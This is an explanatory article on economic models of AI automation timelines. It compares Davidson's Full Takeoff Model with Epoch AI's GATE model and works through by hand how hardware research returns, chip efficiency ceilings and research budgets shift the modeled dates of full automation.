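# How hardware research returns, physical limits and research spending change modeled AI automation dates

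## The two models and their three hardware assumptions

An AI timeline model uses assumptions about technology and spending to estimate the year in which AI could first do most, or all, of the work that people now do. Many of these models are based on computation, because neural networks improve in a fairly regular way when developers train them with more arithmetic. A forecaster can therefore estimate when somebody will be able to afford a training run of a given size, which is easier than estimating directly when AI will be able to do a given job. Computation is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. The forecaster estimates how many FLOP it would take to train AI that can do every task, projects the growth of the largest training runs, and notes the year in which the projection reaches the estimate.

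In the 2020 Bio Anchors report, Ajeya Cotra estimated the computation needed for transformative AI from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. For the price of computation, Cotra used a trend line on which the FLOP a dollar buys double every two and a half years. A trend line can't show what would happen if chip research got ten times the money, or if chips came close to a physical limit. Two later models can address these questions because they treat chip improvements as the result of research spending.

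Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, developed the Full Takeoff Model. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) sets out its reasoning and results. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, wrote the code and ran the simulations, according to the institute's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Epoch AI later built its own model, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, described in *GATE* (2025). Ege Erdil started that project and developed the early prototype, according to Epoch AI's documentation for the model.

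Chip improvement in such a model depends on three assumptions: how much progress an extra dollar of research buys, how far chips can improve before they reach physical limits, and how much the world initially spends on chip research.

### From dollars to a date

The central quantity is effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. For the largest training run, Davidson writes it as a product:

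$$\text{effective compute} = \text{dollars spent on the run} \times \text{FLOP per dollar} \times \text{software efficiency}$$

*GATE* uses hardware efficiency, $H$, which is closely related to FLOP per dollar and measures the computation per year that one dollar of new chips provides. It starts at about $10^{18}$ FLOP per year per dollar, roughly what a buyer gets from a \$40,000 Nvidia H100, the leading chip for AI training when Epoch AI wrote the paper. Software efficiency, $S$, measures how much effective compute one physical FLOP provides. It is defined as 1 at the start of a simulation and rises when researchers find algorithms that reach the same performance with less arithmetic. If $S$ reaches 10, a run of $10^{27}$ physical FLOP counts as $10^{28}$ effective FLOP.

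Effective compute is the product of factors for chip progress, software and spending, so their growth rates add. The time needed to reach a given level is the remaining gap divided by the combined growth rate. In a toy version of his model, with no help from AI in research, Davidson has the effective compute of the largest training run growing by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). The pace drops to about 0.4 once developers can no longer raise the share of the world's AI chips that they give to a single run. At an average of 0.5, four orders of magnitude take about eight years.

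The training requirement is the effective compute that a modeler thinks is enough to train AI that can do all the tasks in question. In both models, the share of tasks that AI can do rises gradually as the largest training run grows toward this requirement, over a range that Davidson calls the FLOP gap. His best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, $10^{36}$ FLOP would train AI that can do all cognitive tasks and $10^{32}$ FLOP would train AI that can do 20% of them. That is a gap of four orders of magnitude, and he considers anything from one to eight plausible.

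Epoch AI borrowed the idea and gave it a formula. Write $T$ for the training requirement, $\Delta$ for the FLOP gap in orders of magnitude, and $C$ for the capability of the best system, in effective FLOP. Below $T/10^{\Delta}$ the share of automated tasks stays at its initial value $f_{\text{init}}$, which is 10% by default. Above $T$ it is 100%. In between it follows a straight line in the logarithm of $C$:

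$$f = f_{\text{init}} + (1 - f_{\text{init}})\,\frac{\log_{10} C - \log_{10} T + \Delta}{\Delta}$$

With the default values, $T$ is $10^{36.5}$, the largest run at the start of 2025 is $5 \times 10^{25}$, and the gap is 0.55 of the orders of magnitude between them, or about 5.9. Automation therefore starts to rise when $C$ passes roughly $10^{30.6}$, and every further factor of ten adds about 15 percentage points.

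$C$ is somewhat larger than the training run. A model that runs for longer, for example by producing many attempts at a problem and keeping the best, can match a bigger model that answers at once. In *GATE*, runtime compute can increase by up to a factor of 100,000, and every factor of 100 in runtime compute substitutes for a factor of 10 in training compute. The maximum increase therefore has the same effect as a training run about 300 times larger. At the default requirement of $10^{36.5}$ effective FLOP, a training run of around $10^{34}$ is enough to make all tasks automatable, although the hardest would be very expensive to perform that way.

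Automation then raises output, and the extra output funds more chips and research, which make the next training run larger. The two models differ in how strongly this loop affects chip research.

### Set rules against a planner

The Full Takeoff Model simulates the world economy in time steps. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, its core is three production functions, which are formulas for the output that a given set of inputs yields. They cover goods and services, hardware research, and software research. Each depends on capital, human labor, effective compute, the current level of automation and a general productivity term. At each step, the simulation calculates the effective compute of the largest run, converts it into a share of automated tasks, and uses the new output to update chips, software and the economy.

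Spending in this model follows a schedule. Davidson supposes that the world "wakes up" to the potential of AI when AI could readily automate 6% of tasks. Before then, the people and equipment in hardware research grow by about 4% a year. Afterwards they grow by about 17% a year, until hardware research takes up 1% of world GDP. The share of the world's AI computation that goes to the largest run triples each year after the wake-up until it hits a cap, and global spending on chips doubles about every three years. Davidson lists as a limitation that nobody in the model weighs costs against benefits, and he calls his investment rules "hacky assumptions".

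Davidson models research itself in much more detail. AI takes over a growing share of the tasks in hardware and software research, somewhat earlier than in the rest of the economy. Davidson thinks that if AI automated half of the research tasks overnight, yearly progress would more than double in the short term, because people could concentrate on the other half while AI did at least as much work on its half as people had done. Automation multiplies the effect of spending, so if human investment doubles research inputs and automation doubles them again, inputs quadruple. The need for machines and equipment limits the speedup, but the limit is generous. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labor with no extra equipment would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. The model also includes a delay between a research advance and the chips that use it.

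*GATE* replaces the schedule with a social planner, a standard device in economics. The planner is an imaginary decision-maker who divides the world's output to maximize the total value of people's consumption over time, discounted at 5% a year. Each year the planner splits output between consumption, new chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. The planner also splits the available compute between training new AI and running existing AI. In the basic version the planner has perfect foresight, and so takes into account from the first year what the training requirement is, how chips will respond to research and where the ceiling is.

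The difference that matters most for the hardware assumptions is that a planner chooses spending in *GATE*, while spending in the Full Takeoff Model follows a schedule. If a user of *GATE* raises the returns to hardware research, each research dollar buys more progress, and the planner can also respond by funding more research or by moving money between chips and research. If the user lowers the physical limit on hardware, the planner can shift money to software or consumption. In the Full Takeoff Model, neither change alters the growth rates in the schedule. Both act through the quality of chips and whatever that affects, including the date of the wake-up, after which spending grows faster. The same parameter change can therefore have different effects in the two models for reasons unrelated to semiconductors.

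*GATE* also has no AI researchers. Its input to hardware research is money, which Epoch AI chose to avoid tracking human and AI labor separately. Automation helps chip research only by making the world richer and research more worth funding. This effect is small, because at the default setting doubling the research budget raises the growth rate of hardware efficiency by about 10%. The effect of automation on chip research is far larger in Davidson's model.

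Perfect foresight is an optimistic assumption, and two optional add-ons weaken it. One makes the planner uncertain about how much compute is needed for automation. The other makes the planner underrate the benefits of research, by a factor of 8 in the default setting, on the grounds that firms that pay for research capture only part of the value it creates for others.

The physical stock of computers needs tracking too, because a better chip does nothing for the chips already in data centers. *GATE* describes the growth of the world's effective compute $C_{\text{world}}$ with this equation, which holds as long as the stock is far below the limit that waste heat would set:

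$$\dot C_{\text{world}} = C_{\text{world}}\,\frac{\dot S}{S} - \delta\, C_{\text{world}} + I_q H S$$

A dot means change per year. Better software increases the whole existing stock (the leftmost term), while the stock wears out or becomes obsolete at a rate $\delta$ of 30% a year. New purchases $I_q$ add compute in proportion to the current $H$ and $S$. Hardware efficiency appears only in the term for new purchases. The cost of expanding the stock rises more than proportionally with the pace of expansion, because fabs and lithography machines take years to build.

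### How chips improve

*GATE*'s law of motion for hardware has four factors:

$$\frac{\dot H}{H} = \theta \times H^{-\phi} \times I^{\lambda} \times \frac{\log H^{\max} - \log H}{\log H^{\max} - \log H(0)}$$

The left side is the growth rate of hardware efficiency. $I$ is yearly spending on hardware research in dollars, and the spending exponent $\lambda$ sets how strongly growth responds to it. If $\lambda$ were 1, doubling spending would double the growth rate. At the default of 0.14, spending ten times as much multiplies the growth rate by only 1.38. Economists call this "stepping on toes", meaning that researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

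The difficulty exponent $\phi$ sets how much harder it becomes to improve chips as they get better. At its default of 0.0769, a tenfold improvement in $H$ lowers the growth rate by 16% if spending stays the same. A negative $\phi$ would mean that past discoveries make new ones easier. The formula permits this, but the range Epoch AI offers users contains only positive values.

The fraction at the end is the ceiling term, where $H^{\max}$ is the model's maximum hardware efficiency and $H(0)$ is the starting value. The fraction starts at 1 and falls linearly in $\log H$, reaching zero at the ceiling. If chips start at $10^{18}$ and the ceiling is $10^{23}$, the fraction is 0.8 after one order of magnitude of improvement and 0.5 after two and a half. The ceiling therefore slows progress from the start, long before chips approach it.

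$\theta$ is a scaling constant with little meaning of its own. Epoch AI solved for it, so that today's chips and today's research budget yield the growth that it takes as its starting point, 27.5% a year:

$$0.192 \times (10^{18})^{-0.0769} \times (10^{11})^{0.14} \approx 0.275$$

Changing an exponent changes the current growth rate as well as future ones, unless the user solves for $\theta$ again. Even small changes matter because the bases are so large. With $\lambda$ at 0.15 and the old $\theta$, for example, chips would start out improving by 35% a year.

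The ratio of the two exponents, $r = \lambda/\phi$, gives the returns to research. Far below the ceiling, and with spending growing steadily, the growth rate of $H$ can stay constant only if the rising $I^{\lambda}$ exactly offsets the falling $H^{-\phi}$, which happens when $H$ grows $r$ times as fast as spending. Each doubling of research input therefore eventually yields $r$ doublings of chip efficiency.

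Davidson fitted a growth model of the same family to historical data and reports about five doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of cumulative research spending. *GATE*'s defaults imply about 1.8 (0.14 divided by 0.0769). Epoch AI started from Davidson's estimate, which it gives as 5.2, and divided 0.4, a spending exponent for research labor, by it to get $\phi$ = 0.0769. It then multiplied the 0.4 by 0.35, because extra money buys less than proportionally more labor, and used the resulting 0.14 as $\lambda$ without adjusting $\phi$. This could be a deliberate discount on money or a mistake in the calibration. Either way, with default settings, the long-run returns to chip research in *GATE* are about a third of those in the Full Takeoff Model.

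The table lists the starting values. The values for GATE come from the appendix to *GATE*. The values for the Full Takeoff Model come from Davidson's summary, except for the range of returns, which comes from Epoch AI's report of his estimate.

| Model | Assumption | Default | Range or qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE | Hardware efficiency at the start, $H(0)$ | $10^{18}$ FLOP per year per dollar | $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ |
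| GATE | Hardware ceiling, $H^{\max}$ | $10^{23}$ FLOP per year per dollar | $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ |
| GATE | Hardware research spending at the start | \$100 billion a year | \$10 billion to \$1 trillion |
| GATE | Spending exponent, $\lambda$ | 0.14 | 0.0625 to 1 |
| GATE | Difficulty exponent, $\phi$ | 0.0769 | 0.01 to 1 |
| GATE | Hardware growth at the start | 27.5% a year | Enters through $\theta$ |
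| GATE | Training requirement | $10^{36.5}$ effective FLOP | $10^{33}$ to $10^{41}$ |
| Full Takeoff Model | Returns to hardware research, $r$ | About 5 | 4.3 to 7.1 |
| Full Takeoff Model | Growth of human inputs to hardware research | 17% a year after wake-up | 4% before; total spending at most 1% of world GDP |
| Full Takeoff Model | Training requirement | $10^{36}$ FLOP with 2020 algorithms | $10^{33}$ and $10^{39}$ in alternative scenarios |
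| Full Takeoff Model | FLOP gap | 4 orders of magnitude | 1 to 8 |

Some of these ranges are very wide. Users can set the exponents in *GATE* independently, so they could in principle combine them into returns anywhere from 0.06 to 100, though almost nobody would defend either extreme.

The gap between the two training requirements is also larger than it looks, because they assume algorithms from different years. Davidson counts FLOP with 2020 algorithms, while *GATE* sets software efficiency to 1 in 2025. Under Davidson's cautious assumption that software efficiency doubles every two and a half years, his $10^{36}$ FLOP is about $2.5 \times 10^{35}$ in 2025 units. *GATE*'s requirement is therefore about 13 times his, rather than the three times given by the unadjusted figures.

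The models also differ in how much research spending can grow. In *GATE* the planner may spend whatever seems worthwhile. World output in the model starts at \$110 trillion, so the initial \$100 billion is about 0.09% of it. Davidson's cap of 1% would allow roughly eleven times as much at that level of output.

### Two outcomes

The automation date is the first year in which AI in a model can do a stated share of tasks, usually 100%. The Full Takeoff Model counts only cognitive tasks, which are those a person could do remotely or does with the brain, and weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. Davidson requires that AI could *readily* automate them, meaning that the necessary engineering and workflow changes would be profitable and organizations could finish them within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run enough copies of the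 AI to replace the people. *GATE* does not distinguish cognitive from manual work, and its training requirement refers to essentially all tasks in the economy, so its 100% is a different and arguably harder milestone.

Takeoff speed is the time from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate 100%, so a smaller number means a faster takeoff. Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. He chose it because a few isolated successes, such as driverless cars, could account for 5%, while by 50% the world might already have changed beyond recognition. AI at 20% could add something like \$10 trillion a year to world output if firms used it wherever it was profitable.

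These are measures of what AI could do. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson separates this "capabilities takeoff" from "impact takeoff", the speed at which AI changes the world. Regulation or caution could stretch the impact over decades after a rapid rise in capabilities. Impact takeoff could also be faster than capabilities takeoff, if firms adopt stronger AI with less delay than weaker AI. He thinks impact takeoff is probably more important, and also harder to forecast.

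A wider FLOP gap slows takeoff but brings full automation earlier, so a slower takeoff does not always mean a later date. If the training requirement stays at $10^{36}$ FLOP and the gap widens from four orders of magnitude to six, AI that can do 20% of tasks needs $10^{30}$ FLOP instead of $10^{32}$. It therefore arrives earlier and starts helping with research earlier, which brings full automation forward. Takeoff takes longer because the largest training run has to grow by six orders of magnitude between 20% and 100% automation.

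Epoch AI calls the dates from *GATE* conditional forecasts rather than its own predictions, because they hold only if the chosen parameters and the model's structure do. It recommends the model mainly for studying the broad qualitative dynamics of automation and regards the exact numbers as much less reliable. Davidson did publish his own probabilities for takeoff speed, after adjusting his model's output by eye for what it leaves out. *GATE*'s software searches for the planner's best plan by repeated small improvements, and for some settings the search goes wrong, so a surprising result may be a solver error. Epoch AI advises changing the parameters slightly to see whether the result changes sharply.

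## What the equations alone say about each hardware assumption

If we fix the path of research spending in advance, we can solve the law of motion for chips in *GATE* by hand. This leaves out the planner's spending decisions and the automation that enlarges the budget, so the result shows only how far each hardware assumption can move chip efficiency within ten years. The figures below are hand calculations of this kind, not simulator output, and a full run could give different numbers.

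The 27.5% growth rate in the equation is continuous, so it compounds to about 32% over a year and doubles efficiency every two and a half years. Epoch AI's documentation for the model gives the same doubling time. All growth rates below are continuous unless the text says otherwise.

### The ceiling over ten years

Suppose that chips would improve by 27.5% a year forever if there were no ceiling. Write $g$ for that underlying growth rate and $L$ for the headroom, measured as the natural logarithm of $H^{\max}/H(0)$. With the ceiling term included, the solution is

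$$\ln\frac{H(t)}{H(0)} = L\left(1 - e^{-gt/L}\right)$$

For the default ceiling of $10^{23}$ FLOP per year per dollar, the headroom is five orders of magnitude, so $L$ is about 11.5. After ten years $gt$ is 2.75, the bracket is 0.212, and the left side is 2.45, which makes chips 11.5 times as efficient as at the start. The efficiency gain is 9.7 times with the lowest ceiling in the published range, $10^{21}$, 12.5 times with the highest, $10^{25}$, and 15.6 times with no ceiling.

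The highest ceiling is 10,000 times the lowest, but after ten years the resulting chips differ by only a factor of 1.3, or 0.11 orders of magnitude. This is partly because ten years of progress at this pace uses up only about one order of magnitude of headroom. The ceiling term starts at 1 under every ceiling, so growth always begins at 27.5%. After ten years the term has fallen to 0.67 under the lowest ceiling and 0.84 under the highest, so growth is still well over half its original rate in either case.

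The gap widens with time, at first roughly with the square of the number of years.

| Years from the start | Ceiling $10^{21}$ | Ceiling $10^{23}$ | Ceiling $10^{25}$ | Lowest to highest, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.7× | 11.5× | 12.5× | 0.11 |
| 20 | 44× | 79× | 106× | 0.38 |
| 30 | 123× | 361× | 637× | 0.71 |

The simulations start in 2025, so the choice of ceiling hardly matters for someone who expects full automation in the mid-2030s, though it does for someone who expects it in the 2050s.

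These numbers assume that underlying growth never slows. With the exponents in *GATE*'s appendix, research spending has to rise by about 15% a year to keep that growth steady, because chips become harder to improve. After ten years, spending is 4.5 times as large.

### Spending more, and finding it harder

Now drop the ceiling and keep research spending constant. Growth starts at 27.5% and declines as chips improve, because of the difficulty exponent $\phi$. The solution is

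$$\frac{H(t)}{H(0)} = \left(1 + \phi\, g_0\, t\right)^{1/\phi}$$

where $g_0$ is the growth rate at the start. With the default $\phi$ of 0.0769, ten years give about 12 times. The spending exponent $\lambda$ doesn't appear in this formula at all. If spending never changes, its only effect is on the starting growth rate, which the scaling constant $\theta$ has already absorbed.

$\lambda$ matters once research spending changes. If the world multiplies its chip research budget by ten on the first day and keeps it there, $g_0$ in the formula rises by a factor of $10^{\lambda}$. The table gives the ten-year gain in efficiency for several values of $\lambda$, with the default $\phi$. The gains that include a ceiling need numerical integration because both kinds of slowdown act at once. The $\lambda$ of 0.4 is the exponent Epoch AI used for research labor before applying its discount for money.

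| Research spending | $\lambda$ | No ceiling | Ceiling $10^{25}$ | Ceiling $10^{23}$ | Ceiling $10^{21}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Any | 12× | 10× | 9.5× | 8.3× |
| Ten times as much | 0.0625 | 17× | 14× | 13× | 11× |
| Ten times as much | 0.14 (default) | 28× | 21× | 19× | 15× |
| Ten times as much | 0.4 | 255× | 118× | 90× | 51× |
| Ten times as much | 1 | 2.6 million× | 34,000× | 8,100× | 650× |

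With the default $\lambda$, moving the ceiling across its whole range changes the result by a factor of 1.4, even though the research budget has grown tenfold. With $\lambda$ at 1, the same move changes it by a factor of about 50, or 1.7 orders of magnitude. The gain without any ceiling would then be 6.4 orders of magnitude, which is more than the default headroom of five, so the ceiling limits the result. Over a ten-year horizon, the ceiling is important only when high $\lambda$ and a spending surge are both present. The row for constant spending shows that high $\lambda$ alone is not enough.

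A $\lambda$ of 1 and a tenfold budget on the first day are both extreme assumptions. A $\lambda$ of 1 rules out both duplicated effort and any rise in chip engineers' wages. Chips would start out doubling in efficiency every three months. If spending instead climbs steadily to ten times its starting level over the decade, the default $\lambda$ gives 18 times rather than 28, and a $\lambda$ of 1 gives about 2,500 times rather than 2.6 million (both without a ceiling).

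The difficulty exponent $\phi$ has a range of 0.01 to 1 in *GATE*, and unlike $\lambda$ it matters even when spending is flat.

| $\phi$ | Constant spending | Ten times as much, $\lambda$ = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15× | 41× |
| 0.027 | 14× | 37× |
| 0.0769 | 12× | 28× |
| 1 | 3.75× | 4.8× |

These figures leave out the ceiling. Most of the slowdown comes from the top end of the range of $\phi$. With $\phi$ at 1, growth has fallen to about 7% a year by the tenth year, and even a tenfold budget barely helps. Chips then stay so far below the ceiling that it hardly matters. The lower end of the range adds little, because a $\phi$ of 0.01 already causes almost no slowdown.

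The table includes a $\phi$ of 0.027 because Epoch AI's documentation differs from the paper. The documentation lists returns to hardware research of 5.2 and a $\lambda$ of 0.14, which imply a $\phi$ of 0.14 divided by 5.2, or about 0.027. The 5.2 matches Davidson's estimate, so the paper's lower figure of 1.8 more likely comes from an oversight.

A threefold difference in returns changes the ten-year gain only from 12 times to 14 with constant spending, and from 28 to 37 with a tenfold budget. Returns to research describe only the long run, which is decades away at these exponents. Until then, each order of magnitude of progress reduces growth by 16% with the larger $\phi$ and by 6% with the smaller one, and ten years bring only one to one and a half orders of magnitude.

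### The starting budget

In *GATE*, the starting research budget can range from \$10 billion to \$1 trillion a year, with a default of \$100 billion. The effect of changing it depends on whether the user then solves for $\theta$ again.

If $\theta$ stays at its default of 0.192, a smaller budget means less research, so chips start out improving by 20% a year with \$10 billion and by 38% with \$1 trillion. But the 27.5% starting rate is meant to be an observation. If the world achieved that growth with only \$10 billion, chip research must be more productive per dollar than Epoch AI assumed, and $\theta$ should go up to match. The starting growth rate is then the same for every budget, and a smaller budget allows more chip progress later because spending can grow by a larger factor.

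The table shows how much this choice matters, using ten-year gains at the default exponents with no ceiling. In the last two columns, research spending jumps at once to \$1.1 trillion a year. This is 1% of the world output that *GATE* starts from, and 1% is also the cap in the Full Takeoff Model.

| Starting budget | Old $\theta$, spending stays at the starting level | Old $\theta$, spending jumps to \$1.1 trillion | Refitted $\theta$, spending jumps to \$1.1 trillion |
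|---|---|---|---|
| \$10 billion | 6.4× | 29× | 86× |
| \$100 billion | 12× | 29× | 29× |
| \$1 trillion | 28× | 29× | 12× |

A larger starting budget speeds up hardware progress in the first of these cases, has no effect in the next, and slows progress in the last. The reported effect of "initial hardware R&D spending" in a sensitivity test is therefore nearly impossible to interpret unless the reader knows how the test handled $\theta$.

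*GATE* treats $\theta$ as a parameter with a range from 0.001 to 1,000, while Epoch AI's documentation lists the starting growth rate as an input instead. With the other defaults in place, the range for $\theta$ covers starting growth from 0.14% a year to about 143,000%. That is still too narrow to preserve the default 27.5% growth for some values of the exponents. With $\lambda$ at 1, the $\theta$ that preserves it is about $7 \times 10^{-11}$, far below the bottom of the range. With $\phi$ at 1, it is about $8 \times 10^{15}$, far above the top. In the documentation's version, the last column of the table applies, and raising the starting budget makes each research dollar less productive.

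Epoch AI warns that the investments the planner chooses near the start can be quite different from real ones, so the \$100 billion starting budget serves mainly to calibrate $\theta$.

Varying the doubling time between two and three years, the range Epoch AI's documentation allows, changes the ten-year gain more than three times as much as varying the ceiling across its whole range. With underlying growth held constant and the default ceiling, a two-year doubling time gives a 20-fold gain over a decade and a three-year doubling time gives an 8.1-fold gain, a difference of 0.39 orders of magnitude.

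Recent chips have improved faster than they would under any of these settings. According to Epoch AI (2026), the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. That is a continuous rate of 40%, and holding it for a decade under the default ceiling gives a 29-fold gain instead of 11.5-fold. Three years is a short record, and the gains came in spurts as buyers moved to each new generation, so the average may depend heavily on where the window starts. Growth since 2016 has been similarly fast, though. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did at launch in 2016, in 2025 dollars, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much. If $\theta$ is unchanged, matching this pace would require the world to start out spending \$1.4 trillion a year on chip research,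 which is outside the permitted range.

### From efficiency to dates

Dividing a gap in effective compute by its growth rate gives years, and the same division converts a gain in hardware efficiency into a shift in the automation date:

$$\text{shift in date} \approx \frac{\text{change in } \log_{10} \text{ of effective compute}}{\text{orders of magnitude of growth per year}}$$

For the denominator, Epoch AI expects compute to grow by about five orders of magnitude per decade on current trends, or 0.5 a year, and cites estimates of another 0.4 a year from better algorithms. The total is 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, or roughly one. The lowest and highest ceilings differ by 0.11 orders of magnitude after ten years, which is about six weeks of growth at that rate.

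The denominator isn't fixed, however. Growth in Davidson's toy model eventually slows to about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. The table converts the ten-year results above at both growth rates.

| Change in assumption | Orders of magnitude after ten years | Shift at 1 a year | Shift at 0.4 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ | 0.11 | 6 weeks earlier | 3 months earlier |
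| Starting doubling time from 3 years to 2 | 0.39 | 5 months earlier | 1 year earlier |
| $\phi$ from 1 to 0.01, constant spending | 0.60 | 7 months earlier | 18 months earlier |
| Budget from \$10 billion to \$1 trillion, old $\theta$, constant spending | 0.64 | 8 months earlier | 19 months earlier |
| The same, refitted $\theta$, spending jumps to \$1.1 trillion | −0.84 | 10 months later | 25 months later |
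| $\lambda$ from 0.0625 to 1, tenfold spending, default ceiling | 2.8 | 2.8 years earlier | 7 years earlier |

The formula is reliable for small shifts but crude for large ones, so the last row gives only a rough sense of scale. A world that gains 2.8 orders of magnitude over ten years would reach the training requirement well before the ten years ended, on a steeper path than the formula assumes.

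Even the small shifts omit some effects, such as the lag between the best hardware on sale and the existing stock of chips. If chips depreciate at 30% a year, efficiency grows at 27.5% a year and spending on chips doubles every three years, as it does after the wake-up in the Full Takeoff Model, then the compute in the stock has an average age of 1/(0.30 + 0.275 + 0.23), or about 1.2 years. The effect of a different ceiling builds up late in the decade, so about a fifth of it hasn't reached the stock by the end, which reduces a six-week shift to five weeks.

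*GATE*'s extra costs for rapid expansion lengthen the lag. Developers who buy new compute equal to the existing stock in one year pay ten times what they would without these costs. At that pace, the same money buys only about 4% more compute that year if chips are 10% better. The shortfall closes gradually, because a smaller stock is cheaper to expand later.

Feedback through automation works in the opposite direction and makes every shift larger, because AI that arrives earlier also raises world output earlier. *GATE*'s production function allows a rough estimate, assuming that AI labor is plentiful wherever AI can do the task, displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and the stock of ordinary capital stays the same. World output is then about 2.6 times as large when AI can do half of all tasks as when it can do a tenth, and about 38 times as large when it can do 90%. If chip research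 kept its share of that output, chips would improve 15% faster when AI can do half of all tasks and 66% faster when it can do 90%. Spending on chips could rise by the full factor of 38. At the default $\lambda$, the feedback therefore comes mostly from buying more chips and only weakly from better ones.

The planner can also reduce the effect of an unfavorable hardware assumption by moving money elsewhere, which no formula with fixed spending can account for.

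### The climb to full automation

The largest training run starts at $5 \times 10^{25}$ effective FLOP, and full automation requires $10^{36.5}$, which is 10.8 orders of magnitude more. Hardware can supply at most 5 of these orders of magnitude with the default ceiling, software at most 4, and extra inference 2.5. More chips have to supply the rest.

More chips are still needed, even though the three maximums add up to 11.5 orders of magnitude. The inference bonus is available from the first day, so it is only a head start. Beyond that head start, the training run still has to grow by 8.3 orders of magnitude, to $10^{34}$. Hardware and software also stay far below their ceilings within a normal planning horizon. Under constant underlying growth, hardware would take 96 years to cover 90% of the headroom below the default ceiling.

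After ten years, hardware has supplied 1.1 orders of magnitude. Software has supplied 2.1, by the same arithmetic at its default starting growth and ceiling. More chips have to supply the remaining 5.1. After twenty years, hardware has supplied 1.9 and software 3.1, which leaves 3.3 for more chips.

Dollars make this easier to judge. The price of the chips for a run of $10^{34}$ effective FLOP that lasts one year is $10^{34}$ divided by $H \times S$. At the start that is \$10 quadrillion, or about 90 years of world output. With the default ceilings it falls to \$6.4 trillion after ten years and \$95 billion after twenty. The automation date is then the year in which the price drops to what somebody will pay. (This ignores adjustment costs, which would raise the price, and any use of the chips after the run, which would lower it.)

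| Hardware ceiling | Years until the run costs \$1.1 trillion | Years until it costs \$100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{21}$ | 14.3 | 22.0 |
| $10^{23}$ | 13.6 | 19.8 |
| $10^{25}$ | 13.3 | 19.0 |

With a fixed budget, going from the highest ceiling to the lowest delays the automation date by one year for a buyer with \$1.1 trillion and by three years for a buyer with \$100 billion. These delays are much longer than six weeks because efficiency alone has to close the gap, and by then hardware and software together are adding less than 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. The six-week figure therefore depends on a continuing boom in spending on chips. If the boom ends before full automation, a low ceiling delays the date by years.

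A low hardware ceiling can put full automation out of reach, depending on the training requirement and on software. The next table gives the price of the final run when hardware and software are both at their ceilings, which is the lowest it can ever be. The software ceiling of 50 is the lowest in *GATE*'s range, and $10^{41}$ is the highest training requirement.

| Training requirement | Software ceiling | Hardware ceiling $10^{21}$ | Hardware ceiling $10^{23}$ | Hardware ceiling $10^{25}$ |
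|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{36.5}$ | $10^4$ | \$1 billion | \$10 million | \$100,000 |
| $10^{36.5}$ | 50 | \$200 billion | \$2 billion | \$20 million |
| $10^{41}$ | $10^4$ | \$32 trillion | \$320 billion | \$3 billion |
| $10^{41}$ | 50 | \$6,300 trillion | \$63 trillion | \$630 billion |

At the default requirement and software ceiling, the final run eventually becomes affordable under every hardware ceiling, though a lower one means a longer wait. With the same requirement but the low software ceiling and a hardware ceiling of $10^{21}$, the price takes about 35 years to fall to \$1.1 trillion. It can't fall below \$200 billion, so a buyer with \$100 billion can never afford the run.

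At a requirement of $10^{41}$, the hardware ceiling alone can determine the outcome. The lowest ceiling raises the minimum price from \$320 billion to \$32 trillion, which is 29% of today's world output. If AI had already made the economy 2.6 times as large, that price would be 11% of a year's output, so partial automation might still make the project affordable. With both ceilings at their lowest, even an economy 38 times the size of today's would need to spend a year and a half of its output.

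Two constraints outside the hardware equation, waste heat and moving data between chips, could limit training before money does. *GATE* uses waste heat to cap the world's computation at $2 \times 10^{38}$ FLOP a year by default and $8.6 \times 10^{34}$ at the low end. The run in the bottom row needs about $6 \times 10^{36}$ physical FLOP, which is within the default cap but would take more than 70 years of the world's computation under the low one. The paper's limitations section also cites work by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, who found that moving data between chips could severely limit training beyond roughly $10^{28}$ to $10^{31}$ FLOP. With the default requirement, the final run takes $10^{30}$ physical FLOP if software reaches its default ceiling, which is within that range, but $2 \times 10^{32}$ if software is stuck at 50, which is beyond it and which cheaper chips wouldn't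 fix.

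## Simulation results from the Full Takeoff Model

Epoch AI ran the Full Takeoff Model under thousands of assumptions and published the results alongside Davidson's report in 2023. These runs include the feedback from automation that the hand calculations above left out. With Davidson's best guess for every parameter, AI becomes able to do all cognitive tasks in about 2044, and the takeoff from 20% to 100% of tasks lasts about five years.

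### One parameter at a time

For the parameter importance analysis, Davidson gave each parameter a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value, where "aggressive" means a faster takeoff. Each test moves one parameter from its conservative to its aggressive value while the others stay fixed. He concludes that these seven parameters matter most for takeoff speed, in this order:

1. The training requirement
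2. The FLOP gap
3. The penalty for doing research in parallel, which is the spending exponent $\lambda$
4. The returns to software research
5. How much easier it is for AI to automate research tasks than tasks in the wider economy
6. How strongly the tasks that AI can't yet do hold back research
7. How far extra runtime compute can substitute for training compute

None of the top seven parameters applies to hardware alone, so hardware returns, the physical limit on chips, the growth of chip research and the delay before new chips reach the market all rank eighth or lower. Chip research still matters because the parallel research penalty and the automation of research tasks affect both hardware and software research.

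The ranking covers takeoff speed but not the automation date, and Davidson's summary doesn't give each item's effect in years. Epoch AI calls the analysis "superficial" and treats the random sampling described below as more important.

A parameter's rank also depends on how unsure the modeler is about it. In Davidson's alternative scenarios, the training requirement ranges from $10^{33}$ to $10^{39}$ FLOP, a factor of one million, while hardware returns range from 4.3 to 7.1, a factor of 1.65. Hardware returns might have ranked much higher if Davidson had been as unsure about them as he was about the training requirement.

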